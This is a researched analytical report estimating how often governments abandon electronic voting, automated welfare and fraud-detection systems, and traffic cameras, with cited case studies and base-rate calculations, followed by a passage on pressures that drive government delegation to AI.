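Counts limited to voting machines show a higher share of countries giving them up. *Electronic Voting and Counting Around the World* (2013), by the National Democratic Institute, an American non-profit, reports that 31 countries had used the machines in binding political elections and 20 still did, so 35 per cent had stopped. The institute took its figures from a study for the Norwegian government by IFES, a foundation that helps countries run elections. But the table in that study, *International Experience with E-Voting* (Barrat i Esteve, Goldsmith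 and Turner, 2012), lists 30 countries, of which 12, or 40 per cent, had stopped. The institute does not explain the difference.

The two organisations count different things. Barrat i Esteve and colleagues included only countries that had used machines in polling stations for a binding political vote, leaving out about 15 that had only held mock elections or were still considering the idea. International IDEA also counts scanners and online voting, which adds countries that adopted them later and have had less time to drop them. It treats a country as a user if any kind of e-voting remains, so it still counts a country that scraps its voting machines but lets citizens abroad vote online.

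Many of International IDEA's entries are also old. Its *ICTs in Elections Database* began with a survey in 2014–2016, and its researchers tend to update a country's entry around its elections, without catching every change. In *Is e-voting currently used in any elections with EMB participation?*, the country-by-country version, 12 of the 34 entries for current users date from 2019 or earlier. The Dominican Republic's entry is from 2017, before problems at half of the polling places with machines interrupted its February 2020 elections, according to *Electronic Voting Worldwide* (2025).

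The total can also stay the same while the countries in it change. The database listed 34 countries as users in both February 2023 and March 2026, but in between, Namibia, Ecuador and Pakistan left the list and others, including El Salvador and Switzerland, joined it.

### From a share to a yearly rate

A share of countries that stopped doesn't take account of time. A country that adopted e-voting in 2022 counts as much as one that adopted it in 1982, although it has had far fewer chances to change its mind. The reversal rate, r, corrects for this because it divides reversals by years of use. If the rate is the same every year, the chance that a country stops within t years is

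1 − e^(−r·t)

The table below applies this to 15 countries with known dates. The stop year is the year of the decision that ended use, or of the last electronic vote if the decision has no clear date. Ongoing use is counted up to 2025, and a single trial counts as one year. If a country has tried several kinds of e-voting, the table covers only one.

| Country | System | Start | Stop | Years of use | Why it stopped |
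|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | machines | 1982 | | 43 | |
| Belgium | machines | 1991 | | 34 | |
| Netherlands | machines | early 1990s | 2007 | 16 | Campaigners exposed security flaws |
| Brazil | machines | 1996 | | 29 | |
| Germany | machines | 1998 | 2009 | 11 | Constitutional Court ruling |
| Paraguay | machines | 2001 | 2008, back by 2021 | 7 + 4 | Most opposition parties wanted paper |
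| Ireland | machines | 2002 | 2004 | 2 | Official commission would not vouch for the system |
| Switzerland | online | 2003 | 2019, back in 2023 | 16 + 2 | Testers found serious flaws |
| France | machines | 2004 | | 21 | |
| Kazakhstan | machines | 2004 | 2011 | 7 | Low public confidence, outdated system |
| Estonia | online | 2005 | | 20 | |
| Finland | online, in polling stations | 2008 | 2008 | 1 | 232 votes went missing and courts annulled the results |
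| Norway | online | 2011 | 2013 | 2 | Political disagreement |
| Australia (New South Wales) | online | 2011 | 2021 | 10 | Voters did not receive login details, and there was too little time to update the system |
| Ecuador | online | 2021 | 2023 | 2 | Problems led to the annulment of results from abroad |

The table contains ten reversals in 227 years of use, so the reversal rate r is 4.4 per cent a year. The chance that a country stops within five years is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.044), or about 20 per cent. With only ten reversals, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 2 and 8 per cent a year.

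Uncertain start dates are a smaller problem. International IDEA's *If e-voting is NOT currently being used, what is the current status* says the Netherlands used e-voting for more than two decades, whereas Barrat i Esteve and colleagues date its first electronic machines to the early 1990s. Adding five years of Dutch use would lower the rate only from 4.4 to 4.3 per cent.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

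The calculation has to include countries that still use e-voting, because each year they keep it is evidence that reversal is uncommon. The ten countries that stopped had used it for a combined 74 years, so counting them alone gives an annual reversal rate of 13.5 per cent and a five-year chance of 49 per cent, which is far too high. Even with the continuing countries included, the table probably overstates the rate, because it has most of the well-documented reversals but only five of the many countries that have never stopped.

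Short trials that nobody recorded have the opposite effect, because a trial that ends after one election adds a whole reversal but only about a year of use. Nepal used machines in one Kathmandu constituency in 2008 and in by-elections in 2014 and 2015, and had dropped them by the 2017 elections. International IDEA knows this from its own programme assistant in the country, and other trials of that size may have gone unrecorded. Adding five trials that each ended after one election would raise the table's rate from 4.4 to 6.5 per cent, and the five-year chance from 20 to 28 per cent.

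A forecaster can use a list of countries that someone else drew up earlier instead of choosing them. In 2012 Barrat i Esteve and colleagues listed 18 countries that were using or piloting voting machines, and International IDEA's table shows which of them later stopped.

| Status in 2012 | Countries | Later stopped | Years from 2012 to latest entry | Reversals per year | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
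| Regular use | 11 | 1 (Japan) | 94 | 1.1% | 5% |
| Pilot | 7 | 3 (Ecuador, Indonesia, Nepal) | 55 | 5.5% | 24% |
| Both | 18 | 4 | 149 | 2.7% | 13% |

This method can miss reversals. International IDEA's definition is broader, so a country that dropped its machines but had begun voting online would wrongly count as having kept electronic voting. The combined rate also rests on only four reversals. But it is close to the rate for 2023 to 2026, when three of 34 users left the list in about three years, or 2.9 per cent a year. About 3 per cent a year, or 14 per cent over five years, is a reasonable starting estimate. Because the gap between pilots and regular use is wide, a forecaster should always check which of the two a government is running.

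### Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany

Three of the reversals in the table involved machines from one Dutch company, NEDAP, and they happened within five years of each other.

Ireland tried electronic voting machines in three constituencies at the 2002 general election. The government then spent €53 million on enough machines for the whole country and planned to use them in June 2004. As opposition grew, it appointed a commission in March 2004, which reported eight weeks later that it could not recommend the system. The software was still changing, so nobody had tested the final version properly. The commission also worried about secrecy, partly because the machines beeped and officials planned to publish every ballot in full. Irish voters rank candidates, so a voter could prove how they had voted by using an unusual ranking of minor candidates as a signature.

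The government cancelled the plan for 2004 but did not give up on the machines. Making them meet the commission's recommendations would have cost an estimated €28 million more. In 2006 the commission judged paper "moderately superior overall", but thought further changes and testing might fix the electronic system. The government kept paying to store machines it could not use until April 2009, when the minister scrapped the project, citing the cost and public dissatisfaction, according to International IDEA. The table dates Ireland's reversal to 2004 rather than 2009 because no Irish voter used the machines in those five years.

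The Netherlands had gone much further, with 97.7 per cent of its municipalities voting by machine by 2006. Critics had complained since 2000, with little effect, that the source code and test reports were secret and that nobody could verify the results. Then the Irish reports led Dutch citizens to ask about their own machines, most of which were the same make as Ireland's. In 2006 a group called "We Do Not Trust Voting Computers" bought some and showed that someone could replace the program chips and alter the results undetected, and that radio emissions from a machine could reveal how a person was voting.

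At parliament's request, the government set up two commissions. The National Democratic Institute's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* reports that the first found in April 2007 that the interior ministry lacked technical knowledge, depended on outsiders such as the vendors, and had ignored warning signs. The second recommended paper ballots on 27 September, and the responsible minister announced the same day that the government would withdraw the rules for approving machines. The campaigners had also gone to court in March, and on 1 October the Amsterdam District Court decertified every NEDAP machine in the country. The National Democratic Institute's *Netherlands* (2013) reports that this left no certified machines, because another maker had already lost its approval. The government withdrew the rules on 21 October, about a year after the group's first publicity.

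The machines were popular in Germany. Cologne tested them in 1998, other cities followed, and nearly two million people voted on them in the 2005 general election. Voters found them easy to use, and officials needed fewer polling stations and staff. Two voters challenged the 2005 election, first before the parliamentary committee that examines election complaints and then in the Constitutional Court. They argued that using the machines was unconstitutional and that hackers could tamper with them.

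The court accepted the first argument in 2009. According to the National Democratic Institute's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, the court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without any specialist knowledge of the subject". The complainants did not have to show that any machine had miscounted. The court did not rule out machines that also record votes another way, such as on paper, but no German government has tried to introduce them. A forecaster relying on user satisfaction in 2005 would have missed this reversal.

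These three reversals are not independent, because they involved the same supplier and the Irish findings prompted the Dutch campaign. Counting them as one would lower the table's rate from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent a year. It would also leave even fewer events to estimate from, so the margin of error is wider than the range of 2 to 8 per cent.

### Switzerland stops and starts again

Geneva became the first Swiss canton to offer online voting in 2003, with a system it had built. Other cantons used a system from Swiss Post, the national postal company. Federal rules capped the share of voters who could take part, so online voting remained a trial for sixteen years. Since 2004, 15 cantons have run more than 300 such trials, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*.

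Both systems closed in 2019. Geneva had already decided to stop developing its own, partly because of the cost. Swiss Post was preparing a new version that would let voters and auditors verify the whole process. In February it published the source code and invited outsiders to attack the system. SwissCommunity's *Notes from the Federal Palace* (2019) reports that these outsiders found serious flaws in the code, which also affected the existing system. Swiss Post withdrew the old system and went back to work on its replacement.

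The federal government rewrote the rules, commissioned an examination of the new system, and in June 2023 allowed three cantons to resume online voting trials. The new rules replaced a formal certification process that had failed to detect the flaws (Barrat i Esteve, *Online Voting*, 2025). The cantons had a system offering complete verifiability for the first time, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council approves resumption of online voting trials* (2023).

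Another failure came on 8 March 2026, when officials in Basel could not open the electronic ballot box. They had the correct code, but none of the three USB sticks they tried worked, and 2,048 votes went uncounted (Swissinfo, *E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026). The canton suspended its trial until at least the end of the year. The other cantons carried on because the fault lay in Basel's access to the system, not in the system itself. In August, Swiss Post reported that its latest public test had found no critical flaws and one high-risk issue. On 29 October, Geneva's parliament voted 78 to 8 to bring back online voting, this time on Swiss Post's system. The planned date is 6 June 2027, provided the federal government grants a licence (Netzwoche, *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback*, 2026).

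Switzerland's record depends on whether a forecaster counts countries or cantons. The country as a whole had one reversal, in 2019, followed by a return. Counting by canton gives several reversals in 2019 and another in Basel in 2026, and Geneva would count as a return only after it had held a vote. Before using a reversal rate, a forecaster should check that it counts the same unit as the forecasting question.

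Switzerland resumed online voting in large part for its citizens abroad, whose postal ballots often arrive too late to count. One study that Barrat i Esteve cites estimated that suspending online voting would lower their turnout by 5 per cent. France paused online voting for its citizens abroad in 2017 because of the risk of cyberattacks and resumed it in 2021. Both pauses lasted four years, and in both countries voters abroad had few good alternatives.

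Most reversals have lasted much longer. The ten reversals in the table total about 121 years without the system, and in that time two countries, Switzerland and Paraguay, brought it back. That is a return rate of 1.7 per cent a year, or about 8 per cent over five years. A forecast of how many governments will be using a system on a given date should include returns as well as reversals, though two cases are barely enough to estimate the return rate.

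### Where electronic voting lasted

Estonia has offered online voting to every voter since 2005. In its 2023 parliamentary election, 51 per cent of votes were cast online, the first time a majority had voted that way in a major election anywhere, according to Democracy Technologies, an online magazine. Estonians identify themselves with the electronic identity card they use for other public services. A voter who was under pressure can vote again later, online or on paper, and the system counts only the final choice.

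Brazil began trials of electronic voting in 1996 and adopted it nationwide in 2000. Its elections had suffered from fraud, and many voters could not read. Invalid votes had averaged 40 per cent but fell to 7.6 per cent in 2002, because voters only had to type a candidate's number and confirm it.

India began using electronic voting machines in 1982, at 50 polling stations in Kerala, and took until 2004 to use them throughout a general election. By 2009 it was using 1.378 million of them. When voters used paper ballots, gangs had invaded polling stations and stuffed ballot boxes. The machines accept no more than five votes a minute, which makes stuffing slow enough for police or officials to intervene.

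### What separated them

Germany and the Netherlands both gave up electronic voting because people could not check the result. India's election commission responded to the same complaint by adding a paper record that voters can see, first in a 2011 pilot, and Estonian voters can verify that the system recorded their vote correctly. But Brazil still uses machines without a paper record, having tried one in 2002 and abandoned it, although ACE Project's *Brazil (voting machines)* notes that political parties can audit the programs. France's machines had no paper record in 2012 either. The Netherlands had used machines that nobody could check for about fifteen years before the problem became a crisis. A system that people can't check can evidently last for a long time, but it is vulnerable to a serious challenge.

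In Estonia, trust in online voting seems to depend more on people being able to check their votes than on their actually doing so. Only 5.5 per cent of online voters verified their vote in 2023, yet surveys have found that between 50 and 80 per cent of the population trust the system.

Courts played a part in at least four of the table's ten reversals. In Germany and the Netherlands, judges ruled on the machines themselves, in cases that citizens and campaigners had brought. In Finland and New South Wales, courts annulled particular elections or ordered them re-run after the technology had failed, and the authorities later gave up on it. Verified Voting's *International Internet Voting* reports that about 20,000 people in New South Wales never received the login details they had requested in 2021. The state had kept the system for six years after researchers reported security vulnerabilities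 in it, and dropped it only when voters visibly lost their votes. A court defeat does not always end a system. France, for example, re-ran part of its 2022 parliamentary election because of problems with online voting, but still used it in 2024.

Going back to paper was also easier in some countries than others, and money was not the main reason. Paraguay had borrowed its machines from Brazil, so it lost little by returning to paper, but Ireland returned to paper even after spending €53 million. Almost every Dutch municipality depended on machines, yet the country needed only months to switch back because paper ballots are simple and Dutch voters trusted them. In Brazil and India, paper voting had worked badly, so going back would have meant more invalid votes or more stuffed ballot boxes. This fits the regional pattern in 2012, when six of the eight European countries that had tried voting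 machines had stopped using them, while interest was growing in South America and Asia.

Estonia doesn't fit this explanation, because it still runs paper voting alongside online voting and could easily go back. Its voters have become used to the online system, and those who try it rarely return to paper. So a good manual alternative makes reversal possible, but a failure or a legal challenge still has to prompt it.

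These comparisons come from a few countries whose outcomes were already known, so they justify adjusting the starting estimate of 3 per cent a year but not replacing it. A rate near 1 per cent is reasonable for a system in regular use where the old method worked badly and nobody is suing. For a pilot that people can't check, with a trusted manual process still running beside it, 5 or 6 per cent is more realistic, or roughly a one in four chance of ending within five years.

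## Automated decision systems that governments withdrew

Researchers can estimate how often countries give up electronic voting because they know roughly which countries adopted it. Nobody has kept a similar record of the software that governments use to check benefit claims, score families for risk or flag suspected fraud. Researchers have collected examples of such systems that governments stopped using, and these show why governments withdraw them and how long withdrawal takes, but not how often it happens.

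### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The largest collection of paused or cancelled systems comes from the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and campaigners in several countries which systems they knew governments had paused or cancelled, then searched news reports, government documents and websites for more. By September 2020 they had found 61, of which 33 were in North America, 11 in Europe outside the UK, 10 in the UK and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. They included any system designed to "help or replace" human decision-making, so the list covers all four levels of delegation.

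More than half of the systems, 32, were in policing and law. Another 12 dealt with welfare and benefit fraud, 5 with child protection, 4 with education and 3 with immigration. In 16 of the policing cases, public bodies, many of them American cities, gave up or banned facial recognition. Campaigners had pressed for these bans for years, and cities probably influenced each other, so the 16 cases are not independent.

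Many of the 61 were never in use, so they don't count as reversals.

| When the government stopped | Systems | Is it a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| During development or investigation | 3 | No |
| Through a ban before any known use | 18 | Usually not |
| After a pilot or test | 9 | Only if the pilot handled real cases |
| After putting the system into use | 31 | Yes |

That leaves 31 to 40 reversals. The number could be slightly higher, because some police forces in the second row may already have tried facial recognition through Clearview AI, which sells it.

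Redden and colleagues also recorded the reasons for each cancellation, often several for the same system.

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the press | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
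| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The reasons add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system. The 19 cases of "legal action" include nine bans passed by city councils and ten legal challenges, eight of which succeeded. One successful challenge ended the Polish scoring system for unemployed people, which a court found had breached the constitutional right to privacy. The count for effectiveness may be too high, since an agency facing criticism may find it easier to admit that a system worked badly than that it was unfair.

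These counts can't show how much each kind of pressure raises the chance of withdrawal. Critical press coverage came before 17 of the 31 systems withdrawn after use were dropped, but the list leaves out every system that a government kept despite bad press.

### Four withdrawals

In 2016, Australia's welfare agency began using a system that became known as Robodebt. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared it with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits. The agency then demanded repayment and left the person to prove that the debt was wrong.

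Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted nearly four years, despite official reviews, press coverage and campaigning. In November 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone and conceded that the debt in that case was invalid. The court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The agency kept comparing tax and benefit records, but it now needed other evidence, such as payslips, before demanding money.

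From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that accused people of fraud and, in many cases, found against them without any official judging the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. By then some of the accused had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency stopped the automated findings and returned the work to staff after pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. In 2017 the state legislature required staff to keep making the findings themselves.

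The Dutch social affairs ministry used SyRI from 2014 to 2020. It combined records from several agencies to flag people for investigation, so formally it only informed officials. It operated in only a few cities and affected far fewer people than Robodebt. The ministry kept SyRI's risk indicators secret. In 2020 a court struck the system down, finding that it breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and Mark and Morison note that the court objected to its opacity. In 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had kept using a slightly adapted version in poor neighbourhoods.

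In 2015, Illinois's child-welfare department began using software to score children named in abuse reports by their risk of serious harm. It stopped in 2017, mainly because the scores were unreliable. Another reason, according to a news report that Redden and colleagues cite, was that staff were alarmed by the software's stark wording, which included predictions of the likelihood of "death". Caseworkers had been investigating the reports all along, so they could continue without replacing the software.

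Redden and colleagues give start and end years for eight systems that were in use or on long trials, including these four. The eight lasted between two and eleven years, with a median of four. That median is too short as an estimate for systems in general, because the research ended in 2020 and a system launched in 2015 could appear on the list only if it was withdrawn within five years. Still, a forecaster should not expect a harmful system launched in 2027 to be withdrawn by 2028, since three of the four systems above caused trouble for years before a court or a higher level of government intervened.

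### Two recent cases that are not reversals

In May 2020 South Africa's social security agency launched an emergency grant and used an automated system to vet applicants. Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the vetting, and the High Court found it unconstitutional and invalid. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal. An appeal in South Africa normally suspends the original order, so the ruling does not yet count as a reversal and may be overturned.

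In November 2026 the British finance minister, John Healey, reportedly scrapped a plan to let officials look at the savings of people applying for universal credit, the main working-age benefit (Lynch 2026, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*). The government dropped the plan before it affected any real cases, so it belongs with the three systems that Redden and colleagues found governments had stopped during development.

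### Kinds of withdrawal

Researchers define withdrawal differently. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision "from above" to stop developing, deploying or using a harmful system, usually after "calls from below". It distinguishes this from repair, which means improving a system that stays in use. To calculate a reversal rate, this definition must be changed to exclude cancelled plans and include harmless systems that an agency drops to save money.

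The outcomes below affect a forecast differently depending on whether it predicts the number of governments using a system or the share of cases software settles.

| Outcome | Example | Does the number of users fall? | Does the share of cases settled by machine fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | Illinois's child-risk scores | Yes | Only if the system settled cases |
| Pause | Facial recognition at a Belgian airport, after a police watchdog intervened | Until the system restarts | Until the system restarts |
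| Human review added | Michigan's fraud findings | Not if the software stays in use | Yes |
| Return under another name | SyRI | Yes for SyRI, no for systems like it | Little lasting change |
| Plan cancelled | British checks on claimants' savings | No | No |

Robodebt doesn't fit exactly into any row. Australia abandoned the calculation that caused the harm but kept the related data matching. A question about whether Australia would "withdraw Robodebt" by 2020 would resolve as yes, even though the government was still using software to look for overpayments.

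The reversal rate can be several times higher or lower depending on what counts as a reversal. Suppose 100 systems run for a year. One closes permanently, one pauses, one closes and returns under another name, and two gain human reviewers. The reversal rate is 1 per cent if only permanent closures count, 3 per cent if the paused and renamed systems also count, and 5 per cent if the two that lost authority to human reviewers count as well.

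A forecaster should decide in advance how long a pause can last before it counts as a reversal. The limit might be one year, with any later restart counted as a return. Under that rule, Switzerland's four years without online voting count as a reversal and the restart as a return, as in the electronic voting table.

### Why a list of cancellations gives no rate

Calculating a reversal rate requires the total years of use, which a list of cancellations doesn't give. Redden and colleagues found 31 withdrawals after use, which could be a tenth of comparable systems if governments had been running 310, or one in a thousand if they had been running 31,000.

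The withdrawals on the list are also an unusual sample. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) drew cases from a public database of AI incidents. It also surveyed people who build AI systems, because the database mostly covered systems already in use and often focused on ethical complaints. Such databases rarely include agencies that quietly let a contract lapse, so forecasters who use them will overestimate the share of withdrawals that follow a scandal.

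Registers can supply the missing total, but only roughly. Redden and colleagues found ten cancelled systems in the UK. If about half of them had been in use, as in the whole list, five were withdrawn from use. The UK register has 125 records. If those systems have run for an average of four years each, they have 500 years of use between them, and the reversal rate is 1 per cent a year.

Both numbers could be badly wrong. If the researchers found only one withdrawal in eight, the rate is 8 per cent. If the register lists only one system in twenty, the rate is 0.05 per cent. The second possibility is realistic, because Mark and Morison cite a Dutch audit finding that only 5 per cent of the AI systems reported by public bodies were in the public register. The dates don't match either, since the list of cancellations stops in 2020 and most of the British records are newer. The rate could be anywhere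 from 0.05 to 8 per cent, which is too wide a range to be much help in a forecast.

The US federal inventory is better for this purpose because it counts withdrawals as well as systems. OMB tells agencies to label a use "retired" if it was in the previous year's inventory and they have since stopped developing or using it. Agencies report each retirement once, so every use marked retired in the 2025 inventory was also in the 2024 one. If 9 per cent of the 2025 entries are retired, as FedScoop reports, there are about 325 of them. That is a one-year retirement rate of about 15 per cent if the 2024 inventory had 2,133 uses, or about 18 per cent if it had 1,757.

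If agencies retired 15 per cent of their AI uses each year, more than half would be gone within five years. But this rate covers AI of every kind. Some of the retired uses never got beyond development, and an office can drop a tool that summarises documents without changing how it makes decisions. Some agencies may also have replaced a retired tool with a newer one. However, Brookings warns that some agencies' entries have no identifier for tracking them from year to year, so a few may have disappeared without being labelled as retired. The rate for software that decides people's cases is probably no higher than 15 per cent.

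### Traffic cameras and their yearly totals

American traffic cameras come closer to what a forecaster needs. Hundreds of local governments choose separately whether to use them, and the resulting fines are consequential decisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has also used news reports to count the governments using cameras since New York City installed the country's first red-light cameras in 1992.

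Red light cameras photograph any vehicle that enters a junction on red, but Hu explains in *Red light running* that police officers or trained civilian staff normally check every picture before anyone receives a ticket. On the scale used here, the camera therefore makes a recommendation and a person decides.

| Date | Communities with red-light cameras | Communities with speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
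| 2000 | 25 | |
| 2005 | | about 20 |
| 2012 | 533 | |
| 2013 | | over 140 |
| 2015 | 467 | |
| July 2018 | 421 | |
| 2020 | about 340 | 152 |
| 2025 | 351 | 338 |
| January 2026 | | 342 |

The red-light camera figure for 2000 comes from the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, and those for 2012 to 2018 come from two IIHS publications, *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016) and *New guidelines for automated enforcement programs emphasize safety* (2018). Peterman's briefing for Congress, *Safety Impact of Speed and Red Light Cameras* (2020), gives the 2020 totals for both camera types and the earlier totals for speed cameras. Smart Cities Dive reports both totals for 2025, and IIHS's *U.S. speed camera communities* (2026) names the latest communities.

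Red-light cameras spread along the steep part of an S-curve for a decade, peaked in 2012 and then declined. Estimates of the peak vary, with IIHS giving 533 communities, a 2014 news report 540 and Peterman about 556. The IIHS figure for 2012 includes every programme that ran at any point in the year, while the 2018 figure includes only those running in a single month. This makes little difference. For 2025, Hu counts 351 communities over the whole year, while IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) found 343 in September.

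From 2012 to 2015 the total fell by about 4 per cent a year, and from 2015 to 2018 by about 3 per cent. The reversal rate was at least this high, because new programmes offset some of the closures. Counting closures directly requires tracking individual places. In *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes*, Hu and Cicchino (2017) did this for cities with more than 200,000 people, and found 57 that had started using cameras since 1992 and kept them, and 14 that ended their programmes between 2010 and 2014.

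If the 57 cities all had cameras throughout those five years, they account for 285 years of use. The 14 that stopped add about 35 more if they stopped halfway through on average. That makes 14 reversals in at most 320 years, or at least 4.4 per cent a year, which gives about a 20 per cent chance that a city stops within five years. The rate is a minimum because some of the 57 probably started after 2010. It is slightly higher than the 3 per cent a year that was a reasonable starting estimate for electronic voting.

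Between 2018 and 2020 the national number of red-light camera programmes fell by about 10 per cent a year, mainly because of Texas. In June 2019 the governor signed a law banning the cameras. Brasuell (2019), in *Texas Bans Red Light Cameras*, reports that the law made cities end their programmes unless a contract prevented it, as was the case in five cities. KLAQ's *List of Texas cities that still have red light cameras* counts 61 Texas programmes before the ban and 4 after it. Outside Texas, the number of programmes fell by about 3 per cent a year.

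Texas counts as 57 reversals in a forecast about a single city, because 57 cities lost their cameras. It counts as one in a forecast about a system that individual states or countries control, because one legislature made the decision. If a higher government can overrule the adopters, the forecast should include a small yearly chance that many of them stop at once.

A higher level of government can also bring a technology back. Virginia let its law authorising red-light cameras lapse in 2005 and restored it in 2007, and cities in northern Virginia then restarted their programmes.

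By contrast, the number of communities using speed cameras levelled off after 2013 and then more than doubled between 2020 and January 2026, although speed cameras attract similar complaints about fines and privacy. The two kinds of camera together accounted for about 670 programmes around 2012 and 690 in 2025, so a forecaster who treated "traffic cameras" as one technology would conclude that hardly anything had changed. Combined figures for AI agents in government could hide similar changes if a ministry drops one use as another spreads.

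### Why places gave up cameras, and why New York didn't

Many places turned off red-light cameras that were working. Hu lists the common reasons as fewer tickets, trouble paying for the programme and opposition from residents. Tickets fall partly because drivers stop running red lights, so an effective programme can lose income. Hu and Cicchino estimated that fatal red-light crashes in the 14 cities that stopped between 2010 and 2014 were 30 per cent more frequent than they would have been with the cameras on. When they included five cities that stopped earlier, around the time of the recession, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

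Evidence that a system works doesn't guarantee that a government will keep it. Doubts about effectiveness top Redden and colleagues' table of reasons for withdrawal, but the researchers were looking for troubled systems, so their list may underrepresent systems that worked and were withdrawn anyway.

New York City has run red-light cameras for more than thirty years, throughout the period when other cities were dropping them. Smart Cities Dive credits the programme with cutting red-light running by 73 per cent, but other cities had good results too. Hu points out that New York treats a camera ticket like a parking ticket, so the fine goes to the vehicle's owner and nobody has to prove who was driving. Drivers therefore have less at stake and fewer grounds to contest a ticket in court.

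New Jersey began its camera programme as a five-year pilot that would end in December 2014 unless the state renewed it. According to *Red light camera use declines, speed cameras rise* (2014), Governor Chris Christie indicated that the state would let it lapse, which took less effort than passing a law to abolish it. The National Academies' guidelines recommend that camera programmes address a real safety problem, operate openly, undergo regular evaluation and rest on a law that clearly authorises them without fixing every detail.

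The German tax filter is closer to Robodebt and MiDAS, because all three checked what people had declared against limits or records. The filter survived years of critical audits, perhaps because its mistakes mostly favoured taxpayers, whereas people accused under the Australian and American systems had reason to protest and sue. Of the systems described here, those that wrongly took money from people ended within four years, while the German filter is still growing.

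## What speeds delegation to AI and what provokes a backlash

The German tax filter kept growing while Robodebt collapsed, so a single base rate for all automated systems would have been wrong about both. A forecaster has to adjust the base rate for the pressures on a particular government. A pressure can change the chance that the government adopts a system, the share of cases that software settles, or the chance of a reversal, and it often changes only one of these.

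### Backlogs and staff cuts

Suppose an office receives 5,000 claims a month and has 100 officials who settle 50 each. If the government cuts 40 officials, the remaining 60 can settle only 3,000 claims, and the backlog grows by 2,000 a month. The office could let software settle 40 per cent of claims alone, which would raise the share of automated decisions. Or it could give the remaining officials software that recommends an outcome and have them sign everything. Each claim would then get 60 per cent of the attention it got before, and effective authority would move to the software even though no official statistic would change.

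The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and runs buildings for the rest of the federal government, is a much-cited example. Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that in April 2026 the agency announced plans to automate a million work hours annually, after losing nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024. The deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, set out the goal in a speech covered by Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). That article describes the goal as saving and automating a million hours of "repetitive, manual workflows", but gives no time period.

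Progress towards the goal is also hard to judge. In April Lynch said the agency had *identified* about 400,000 hours. In June he gave the same figure for hours that automation had already "unlocked", according to Nextgov's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). He attributed another 500,000 hours to staff pointing out tasks the agency could drop or simplify, so more than half of the claimed saving didn't come from automation.

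Even a million hours a year, or about 480 full-time jobs, would replace only a small part of the lost labour. If GSA had about 12,000 employees before the cuts, losing 40 per cent of them removed about ten million hours a year. The plan therefore leaves most of the pressure from the cuts in place, and that pressure may matter more to a forecast than the plan does. Government Executive (2026) reports that GSA also published a playbook so that other agencies could start their own automation programmes.

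None of this work involves deciding citizens' cases. The closest GSA comes is Login.gov, which people use to prove their identity to federal websites. GSA's chief innovation officer, David Shive, told the conference Nextgov covered that the agency had "turned on AI" there and that the rate of effective identity checks had gone "way up". Someone who fails a check may be unable to claim a benefit online, but GSA gave no figures on how often people are wrongly failed.

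The best evidence that overload shifts decision authority is still the "wave-through days" at German tax offices, when staff cleared backlogs by accepting returns unchecked. This evidence shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Governments can also clear a backlog by law. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (Australian Government, 2026) describes a change under which a request to reassess someone's plan counts as refused if the agency hasn't decided it within 90 days. The applicant can then ask for a review. When the agency is slow, people are therefore refused without an official or a program judging their cases, which relieves some of the pressure to automate and moves the work to the reviewers.

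### Orders from the top

A leader can make adoption compulsory, as the UAE's prime minister did. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and issued another aimed at removing barriers to AI development. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Action Plan that followed in July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, some of which concern the government's own adoption of AI.

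GSA's own figures suggest that staff respond quickly. Lynch said that regular AI use rose from about 15 per cent of employees at the start of the administration to roughly 70 per cent by June 2026, or 55 points in about 17 months. German tax offices needed far longer to raise their automated share by 15 points. But letting software settle a case is harder than opening a chatbot account, because it requires data, tested rules and somebody willing to answer for the mistakes.

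Orders can also be short-lived; the one Trump revoked had lasted less than fifteen months. An order makes adoption more likely in the near term, but a forecast that runs past the next election should include the chance that a successor revokes it. A system that already settles thousands of cases is harder to withdraw than the order behind it, because the agency may no longer have the staff to do the work by hand.

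Official statements of progress deserve little weight unless officials specify what they are measuring. Shive said GSA's work on AI was "50% of the way there" and would probably reach 90 per cent by June 2027, but he didn't say what the percentage measured.

### Officials' own use of AI

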